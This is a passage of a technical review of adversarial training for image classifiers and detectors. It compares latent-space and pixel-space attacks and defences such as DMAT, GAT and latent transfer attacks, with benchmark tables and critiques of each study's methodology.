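On MNIST, joint training came within a point of each single-attack classifier's accuracy on the attack that classifier was trained against. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.4 points below pixel training under PGD and 1.9 points above latent training under the latent attack. Its clean accuracy was 1.5 points below that of pixel training and 12.6 below the 91.80% of ordinary training, so the VAE's blurred images did not help clean accuracy.

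Ten-step PGD reduced the jointly trained classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 points more than single-step FGSM did. This gap looks oddly small, because ten steps should do clearly more damage than one, and the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 classifier lost another 6.2 points under PGD. Either FGSM worked unusually well on the jointly trained classifier, or PGD failed to find the most damaging images. AutoAttack would distinguish the two cases, but Xiao and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD.

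The pair search of Ilyas and colleagues also combines the two kinds of training, but it alternates between them instead of adding their losses.

### Why two attacks might protect against a third

The two-pixel images suggest one way that training on both attacks could protect a classifier against a third attack it never saw in training. Suppose the third attacker can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.4. Latent training can leave a classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂, whose boundary is 0.1 away from the class 1 image at (1, 0). Pixel training can leave one with the score x₁ − 0.8, whose boundary is 0.2 away. The third attack fools both classifiers. If training on both attacks shrinks the weight on x₂ to zero and moves the threshold on x₁ to 0.5 or below, the boundary is at least 0.5 away and the third attack fails.

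Against ℓ2 attacks on OM-ImageNet, latent training reached 5.92% accuracy, pixel training 41.98%, and DMAT, which combines the two, 51.36%. Adding latent attacks to pixel training therefore improved protection, though latent training alone gave little.

Training on both kinds of attack doesn't cover long moves away from the learned manifold. Pixel attacks cover all directions but only short distances, and latent attacks cover long distances but only along the manifold. For example, if training leaves a weight of 0.3 on x₂, an attacker who can change x₂ by 5 lowers the score of the class 1 image from 1 to −0.5.

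Lau and colleagues offer a related explanation for the flow model, Glow, which splits its code into four levels. When they attacked only the first level, the changes looked like pixel noise or a Gabor pattern. At higher levels, the changes followed the shape of the object, a leopard in their example. An attack on the whole code combines all of these, so the classifier may learn to resist many kinds of change at once. They support this with pictures of the perturbations, but did not test training on one level at a time.

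The gains from joint training could also have causes unrelated to the manifold. DMAT's classifier trains on twice as many attacked images as pixel training does, and Lin and colleagues ran no control that used the same computation on pixel attacks alone. Mixup also helps against unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, IAT, which uses mixup but no latent perturbations, scored 59.09% against the elastic attack, almost the same as IJSAT's 59.74% and far above pixel training's 45.16%. On OM-ImageNet, IAT gained 7.3 points over pixel training on fog, more than half of DMAT's gain. On ℓ2 it gained only 1.3 points, compared with DMAT's 9.4, so the ℓ2 result is the best evidence that latent attacks contribute something specific.

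### How hard the tests were

Lin and colleagues left out the extremely high strengths at which Kang and colleagues had run the same attacks, because their own attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it is easier than one that must produce a particular class. This is a fair reason to lower the strength, and the attacks were still strong enough to bring the ordinary classifier's accuracy below 2%.

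An undefended classifier is a weak baseline, though. Each attack ran at a single strength, and the ranking of methods can change at another. A method that makes a classifier robust to moderate fog may not help it in thick fog. Accuracy at several strengths would show how far DMAT's advantage extends.

The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper by Lin and colleagues includes the sentence "I don't believe the claim that this defense works", though it praises OM-ImageNet as a way to test defences on images that lie exactly on a manifold. Later AutoAttack results give this doubt some support. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of DMAT with a GAN fell from 45.01% under PGD-20 to 34.08% under AutoAttack, twice the drop for pixel training. With Glow it fell by about six points, compared with about five for pixel training, so the GAN's poor copies of the images probably account for much of its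 larger drop.

Lau and colleagues' joint test attack was not exhaustive either. An attacker who may change both the latent code and the pixels can leave the code alone, so the strongest joint attack must lower accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack with the same ε. Yet their 50-step joint attack left the pixel-trained classifier with 45.71% accuracy and the GAN version of DMAT with 36.78%, compared with 44.71% and 34.08% under AutoAttack. Both classifiers' true accuracy against joint attacks must therefore be lower than reported.

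Newer attacks also combine the two spaces, but differently. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE for an image that raises the loss of a substitute classifier, to which the attacker has full access, and then uses that image against other networks. A penalty discourages the decoded image from moving more than a set ℓ∞ distance from the original. The joint space attack adds its two perturbations together, whereas this one searches for changes that are small in pixels and produced by a latent code. These changes are smooth and mostly low-frequency, unlike the fine noise of ordinary pixel attacks. If the pixel limit were strict and no larger than ε, the pixel half of DMAT would already cover such images, but the penalty allows the attack to exceed the limit.

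## Results on natural images, newer generators and other tasks

DMAT's best results come from OM-ImageNet, which favours any method that trains with a generator because a single StyleGAN made every training image, test image and latent attack. Lin and colleagues chose this design because ordinary photographs make it hard to separate the effect of a training method from that of the generator's errors. But a classifier used on real photographs has to deal with those errors. If StyleGAN smooths away the texture of fur, the fur is equally smooth in training and testing, so the classifier is never tested on real fur texture.

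### The original photographs behind OM-ImageNet

Lin and colleagues had kept the original photograph for each of the 7,200 test images, so they also tested the trained classifiers on those photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and only its first row uses generated images. It leaves out the ℓ1 attack, whose figures are unreliable.

| Test | Ordinary | Pixel | Latent, one step | Latent, five steps | DMAT |
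|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, generated copies | 74.72 | 73.31 | 80.77 | 78.10 | 77.96 |
| Clean, photographs | 67.21 | 71.08 | 79.15 | 73.88 | 74.72 |
| PGD-50 | 0.00 | 37.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 34.63 |
| Fog | 0.38 | 23.28 | 23.41 | 32.34 | 36.25 |
| Snow | 0.35 | 45.88 | 24.00 | 36.66 | 50.56 |
| Elastic | 0.69 | 46.72 | 33.53 | 46.50 | 54.14 |
| Gabor | 0.04 | 46.17 | 2.53 | 7.25 | 45.39 |
| JPEG | 0.00 | 9.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 13.29 |
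| ℓ2 | 1.26 | 39.72 | 3.70 | 8.38 | 48.42 |

Every classifier was less accurate on the photographs than on their generated copies. The drop was 7.5 points with ordinary training and between 1.6 and 4.2 points with the four kinds of adversarial training. This is probably because the ordinary classifier had learned details specific to StyleGAN's output, while attacks during adversarial training made such details less useful.

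On photographs, DMAT beat pixel training by an average of 6.2 points across the six unseen attacks in the table, the same margin as on the earlier images. But it trailed pixel training by 2.7 points under PGD-50, up from one point, and was slightly worse under Gabor noise. Its lead on clean images shrank from 4.65 to 3.64 points.

However, Lin and colleagues trained all five classifiers on generated images. They had the photographs, and someone who wanted to classify photographs would train on those, so the 67.21% for ordinary training is a low baseline. If an ordinary classifier trained on photographs reached 74.72% on photographs, the same accuracy that the ordinary classifier in the table reached on generated images, one-step latent training would lead by 4.4 points instead of 11.9, and DMAT wouldn't lead at all. Pixel training on photographs might also beat the 71.08% and 37.32% in the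 table. The results show that a classifier can learn from StyleGAN's copies and still work on photographs, but not that training on the copies is better than training on the originals.

### DMAT on CIFAR-10 photographs

Lau and colleagues, who include several of DMAT's inventors, later criticised it for using generated images in both training and testing, since the images a classifier meets in practice are natural ones. Their CIFAR-10 experiments provide the test on natural images that OM-ImageNet lacks, with a pixel-trained baseline that learned from the original photographs. DMAT did badly there under AutoAttack, but it did well against attacks that none of the classifiers had trained on:

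| Training | Elastic | JPEG | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 45.16 | 26.71 | 18.75 |
| DMAT, with a GAN | 56.72 | 38.42 | 28.60 |
| TRADES | 54.73 | 32.55 | 22.72 |
| IJSAT | 59.74 | 30.01 | 23.18 |

DMAT beat pixel training by 10 to 12 points on each unseen attack, and it had the highest accuracy of all the methods compared under the JPEG and ℓ2 attacks. Lau and colleagues attribute these gains to the GAN's inexact copies, which they also blame for the low accuracy under AutoAttack. A classifier trained on copies whose details differ from the originals may learn to rely less on those details.

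Another possible explanation is that the three unseen attacks overestimate DMAT's robustness. DMAT's large drop under AutoAttack suggests that PGD misses many of its weaknesses, and the unseen attacks may miss them too because they also follow the gradient. A gradient-free attack would show how much of the gain is real.

### Sampling codes instead of inverting photographs

Inverting 76,680 images, as Lin and colleagues did, takes a lot of computation, and the copies are never exact. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) avoided inversion by attacking images that StyleGAN had made from random codes, and used real photographs for the other half of the training.

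They attacked two kinds of input to StyleGAN's synthesis network. The style values, which the network computes from the code w, control things like viewpoint, furniture and colour. The noise inputs are grids of random numbers that StyleGAN adds at every layer to vary fine details. Their method, Generative Adversarial Training (GAT), works as follows:

1. Sample a random code and generate an image.
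2. Find the class that the classifier considers least likely for it, and change the style values or the noise inputs in small steps that make this class more probable.
3. Stop when the classifier's answer changes. If this takes more than ten steps, discard the image.
4. Train the classifier on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

To make the attacked images more varied, they changed a few neighbouring layers at a time. They set no explicit limit on the size of the change, but limiting the number of steps also limits the change. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, each step changed a style value by 0.004, so ten steps can change it by at most 0.04.

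They tested GAT on five tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for object detection, where it gives average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of false alarms. The attacked images were made with the same kind of attack used in training.

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, GAT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of scene (LSUN) | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
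| Male or female faces (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Segmentation | 67.9 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 60.2 |
| Object detection | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

Clean accuracy rose on all five tasks, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Any one of these gains is small enough to come from a lucky training run, but a gain on all five is less likely to be luck. On CIFAR-10, latent training with a VAE had lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. GAT used a better generator, much shorter attacks and clean photographs in every batch, and any of these could explain the difference.

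Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and detection finds and labels the objects in an image. For both tasks, Poursaeed and colleagues replaced StyleGAN with SPADE, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions into a picture. The attack changes the numbers that SPADE computes from the map but not the map itself, which serves as the label for the attacked image. These labels are accurate only if SPADE draws each region where the map puts it.

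GAT also gave a small gain on photographs from another source. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier on LSUN to tell cars from cats and tested it on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 92.0% with GAT and 91.4% without.

#### Do people agree with the labels?

Poursaeed and colleagues had three paid workers label each of 4,800 attacked LSUN images from a list of possible classes. Studies of latent training had mostly omitted this kind of human check. The majority answer matched the original label for 98.7% of the images with changed style values and 99.7% of those with changed noise inputs.

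This supports their disagreement with Gowal and colleagues, who left StyleGAN's coarse levels unchanged because those levels might determine the class. Short attacks on the coarse levels seem to be safe for scene types, cars and cats, but this doesn't show that they are safe for classes that differ mainly in shape, such as the digits 5 and 6.

They also asked workers whether images were real or generated. The workers took 74.7% of StyleGAN's unattacked images for real photographs, and 70.8% of those with attacked style values. So the attack made the images only slightly less realistic, and most of the shortfall from 100% was already present in the unattacked images.

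For comparison, Poursaeed and colleagues trained on images from a 2018 attack by Song and colleagues, which searches a GAN's latent space for images that fool the classifier while a second classifier still gives the intended label. Training on these images lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that requiring the two classifiers to disagree produces poor images. Training on attacked images from a generator therefore doesn't always help, and the gains from GAT depend on how the search chooses the images.

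#### Unseen attacks on LSUN

Poursaeed and colleagues compared GAT with training on other attacks. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, the recolouring attack changes colours, and the perceptual attack uses a measure of visual similarity to limit changes. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training | Clean | GAT attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
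| Pixel (PGD) | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Spatial | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

Classifiers trained on spatial changes or recolouring had little resistance to other attacks, and pixel training also protected against recolouring but not the other attacks. GAT and perceptual training protected against all the attacks to some degree. On PGD, spatial and recolouring attacks, which neither method had trained on, GAT averaged 46.5% accuracy and perceptual training 43.0%. GAT's advantage comes from its higher clean accuracy, because it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under these attacks (52%) than perceptual training did (59%).

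GAT's 39.4% accuracy under PGD is surprising, because the latent-trained classifiers of Lin and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues had almost no accuracy under that attack. The noise inputs may explain the difference. StyleGAN adds noise at every layer, and the finest layers have a noise value for each position in the image, so an attack on these values can change fine detail almost pixel by pixel. Part of GAT's training may therefore resemble pixel training. Alternatively, PGD may not have found the worst images. Testing with AutoAttack, or training a version of GAT that attacks only the style values, would distinguish between the two explanations.

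The attack also worked on a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This guarantees that no change below a certain ℓ2 length can alter the answer. The smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% when Poursaeed and colleagues attacked the noise inputs and to 21.7% when they attacked the style values. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because the attacks can move an image further than the length it covers.

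### Attacking a diffusion model's starting noise

Stable Diffusion starts from an array of random numbers, called the starting noise, and removes noise from it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A decoder then turns the result into an image. If the sampling method is deterministic, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, so the starting noise can serve as the latent code.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training in latent space to detectors, which classify images as real photographs or generated. Detectors often work almost perfectly on images from the generator they were trained on but fail on images from others. Every image Stable Diffusion makes is a generated image, so a latent attack can't change the correct label and needs no radius to protect it.

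Their procedure was:

1. Train a detector on real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.
2. Write 1,000 prompts of the form "photo of a [label]", one for each ImageNet class.
3. For each prompt, generate an image from random noise. Then adjust the noise by gradient descent until the detector takes the image for a real photograph, for at most 100 steps. The prompt and Stable Diffusion itself stay the same.
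4. Repeat with other starting noise until there are six successful images for each prompt, 6,000 in all.
5. Add these images to the training data with the label "generated" and continue training the detector.

The images are optimized against the original detector and stay fixed during training, so this is not the full min–max procedure. Keeping them fixed avoids a large amount of computation, because every attack step must backpropagate through all the denoising steps. With 50 denoising steps and ten attack steps, each training image would need 500 forward and backward passes through the denoising network, and standard adversarial training would repeat them in every epoch.

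The main detector used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with one new layer added to make the decision. The test set, GenImage, contains images from eight generators, of which only Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared in training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. LoRA changes a trained network by adding small matrices to its weights, and the LoRA rank sets the size of these matrices.

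| Added training images | What they trained in the second round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.20 |
| Pixel attacks, nine versions | LoRA, rank 4 | 81.76 to 83.49 |
| Attacks on the starting noise | Only the new layer | 84.07 |
| Attacks on the starting noise | The whole network | 84.98 |
| Attacks on the starting noise | LoRA, rank 16 | 91.84 |
| Attacks on the starting noise | LoRA, rank 8 | 91.27 |
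| Attacks on the starting noise | LoRA, rank 4 | 94.63 |

The largest gains were on generators unlike Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose from 57.53% to 97.34% on BigGAN, a GAN, and from 53.82% to 83.82% on ADM, an earlier diffusion model. With only 6,000 extra images, the average gain was 15.4 points, by far the largest benefit reported for any form of latent training on realistic images.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the latent attacks. In the fairest comparison, between detectors that used rank-4 LoRA, the attacks on the starting noise beat the best pixel attack by 11.1 points. When only the new layer was trained, the gain over the original detector was 4.9 points. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these results with LoRA training on 6,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion images made from the same prompts. That comparison would show whether the search for misleading noise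 matters or whether the extra images and training are enough.

The method also worked much less well on a second detector, a ResNet-50. The detector's average accuracy rose from 70.18% to 74.13%, but its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator whose images it was trained on, fell from 99.30% to 84.11%.

The improvement was modest on images collected from the internet. On the Chameleon benchmark, the best detector reached 66.05% accuracy, compared with 62.60% for the best earlier method trained on the same data. It recognised 90.17% of the real photographs but only 33.93% of the generated images. These figures imply that about 43% of the benchmark's images are generated, so a detector that always answered "real" would score about 57%.

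Zhou and colleagues also built a benchmark from newer generators, including Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, and the detector averaged 96.78% on it. Some other detectors scored below 1% on parts of this benchmark, which would hardly be possible if half of the images were real. So the 96.78% is probably the share of generated images the detector caught, and doesn't account for false alarms on photographs.

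Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors learn patterns tied to the starting noise, which they call latent prior bias. The successful attacks fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a gradient search can fool most networks through almost any input that affects the image. After the second round of training, a new attack succeeded on 25% of 100 prompts, compared with 75% for the original detector, and needed far more steps. Detectors that generalised better also resisted the attack better, as Stutz and colleagues would have predicted. But the comparison covered only three detectors, and the same training changed both generalisation and resistance.

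### Hidden layers and intrinsic dimension

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) argue that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve generalization, in language models as well as image classifiers. They also argue that the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations determines which kind of example a perturbation tends to produce.

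The reasoning resembles that of Haldar and colleagues. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 numbers, but its activations for real inputs vary in only 20 independent ways. Of the 1,000 independent directions in which the layer can be perturbed, 980 lead off the manifold, so a perturbation will mostly be off-manifold. If the activations vary in 900 ways, most perturbations will stay close to the manifold.

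Altinisik and colleagues found low intrinsic dimension in the early layers of image classifiers and of decoder-based language models, which generate text. They found it in the later layers of encoder-based language models, which turn a whole text into a representation for tasks like classification. This difference would explain why adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate, whereas perturbing the inputs of encoder-based models reduces accuracy only slightly and adds little robustness.

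They used this in their method, SMAAT, which perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. In encoder-based models this is a late layer, so each attack step only backpropagates through the layers after it. SMAAT cut GPU time by 25 to 33% and greatly improved robustness on tasks including sentiment classification, safety filtering and text generation, with accuracy on unattacked data comparable to that of ordinary training.

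SMAAT perturbs hidden activations rather than a generator's latent codes. Its results therefore support the general idea that a perturbation's direction determines its effect, but they are not evidence that a generator's latent space is a good place to find perturbations. For image classifiers, the theory also predicts the usual result of adversarial training in pixel space, but so do many other explanations.

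### New latent attacks against existing defences

Attackers have also used the newer generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* searches the codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE. Its experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five existing defences: adversarial training, two trained networks that denoise or purify the image, randomised smoothing, and DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model.

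The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the defence. The attacker prepared the images on a ResNet-50 for the first two columns of figures and on a VGG-16 for the last.

| Defence | Best earlier attack, ResNet-50 | Latent Transfer Attack, ResNet-50 | Latent Transfer Attack, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.5 | 57.6 | 74.4 |
| Denoising network (HGD) | 77.4 | 91.3 | 99.4 |
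| Purifying network (NRP) | 57.7 | 77.3 | 93.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | 40.6 | 64.1 | 82.0 |
| DiffPure | 35.5 | 63.9 | 88.1 |

Defences that work by cleaning the image were weakened most. A denoiser can recognise and remove the fine noise of a pixel attack, but the smooth changes from a latent attack follow the image's shapes and look more like image content. Adversarial training was the hardest defence to break in both cases. Part of the 57.6% success rate against it may be ordinary error, since even the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded 40.9% of the time, and adversarially trained ImageNet networks misclassify many unattacked photographs.

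However, the images seem to exceed the attack's nominal limit of 16/255 per pixel, which the penalty enforces only loosely. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as pixel error grows, was 22.3 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 20 brightness levels out of 255. If no pixel changed by more than 16 levels, the ratio would be at least 24.0 decibels. An attack that can change images more than the others will naturally succeed more often.

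People could also see the changes. Eight participants judged single images as original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, but only 19.0% of the attacked ones, about the same as for one of the pixel attacks. Participants weren't asked whether they could still name the object, so the experiment doesn't show how often the attack changed the correct class. The five defences also didn't include latent training or DMAT, which one would expect to help most against smooth changes like these.

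In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sees only the classifier's answer, with no probabilities or gradients. They use an autoencoder with encoder E and decoder G, and remove its reconstruction error in a simple way. For an image x with code z = E(x) and a changed code z′, the attacked image is

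$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z') - G(z)$$

If the code doesn't change, the attacker gets back the exact original, whereas an ordinary latent attack would return a blurred copy. The search starts from a misclassified code and finds a point on the decision boundary. It then runs the classifier on many small random changes to find which way the boundary faces, and follows an arc towards a point on the boundary closer to the original code. Gradient masking doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack never uses the classifier's gradient.

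Khine and colleagues argue that their formula also gives the attacker a larger space to search. They prove that the differences between all pairs of generated images have at most 2k dimensions, where k is the length of the code. But G(z) is fixed when the attacker starts from a particular image, so the reachable images are the learned manifold shifted by x − G(z), which still has at most k dimensions. The formula's advantage more likely comes from starting at the exact photograph.

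After 5,000 queries to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the attacked images had a structural similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The best of the four pixel attacks in the comparison reached 0.860. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the gap was much smaller (0.994 against 0.981). The paper also reports that the attack succeeds against adversarially trained networks.

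The formula could also be useful for defence. Latent training on CIFAR has suffered from the generator's blurred copies of photographs, and adding only the change G(z′) − G(z) to the original photograph would avoid them. The resulting image wouldn't lie exactly on the learned manifold, so a person would still have to check whether it looked natural.

### Generated images without an attack

Diffusion models contribute to adversarial training mainly by supplying extra images. Researchers generate a large number of images once, label them, and run pixel-space adversarial training on them and the original photographs. This is simpler than attacking latent codes and needs no backward passes through the generator during training. The extra images help robustness generalize to new images.

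The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, which has no entries newer than 2024, came from this approach and reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result Lau and colleagues obtained with latent perturbations was 49.10%, for TRADES with their joint attack. This gap is weak evidence about latent attacks, because Lau and colleagues used a small ResNet-18 and no extra images, while the leading network is far larger. A fair test would train the same network on the same number of generated images, with and without attacks on the images' latent codes.

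For clean accuracy, there is a comparison closer to this. Lau and colleagues list the results of several ways to augment the CIFAR-10 training set, including two that perturb the codes of Glow, their reversible generator. One perturbs the codes at random and the other searches for a high loss:

| Training | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 |
| Latent training with a VAE-GAN | 94.2 |
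| Mixup | 95.9 |
| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 96.0 |
| Random changes to Glow's codes | 96.3 |
| Attacks on Glow's codes | 96.6 |
| IJSAT without pixel perturbations | 96.9 |

Attacking Glow's codes raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but random changes to the codes gave 1.1 of those points, so the search added only 0.3. Hiding a patch of each image, which needs no generator, came within 0.6 points of the attacks. The VAE-GAN lowered accuracy by a point, so on photographs the choice of generator mattered more than whether it was attacked.

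IJSAT scored 84.6% on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, only slightly above the 84.1% of a method that limits its perturbations by visual similarity and uses no generator.
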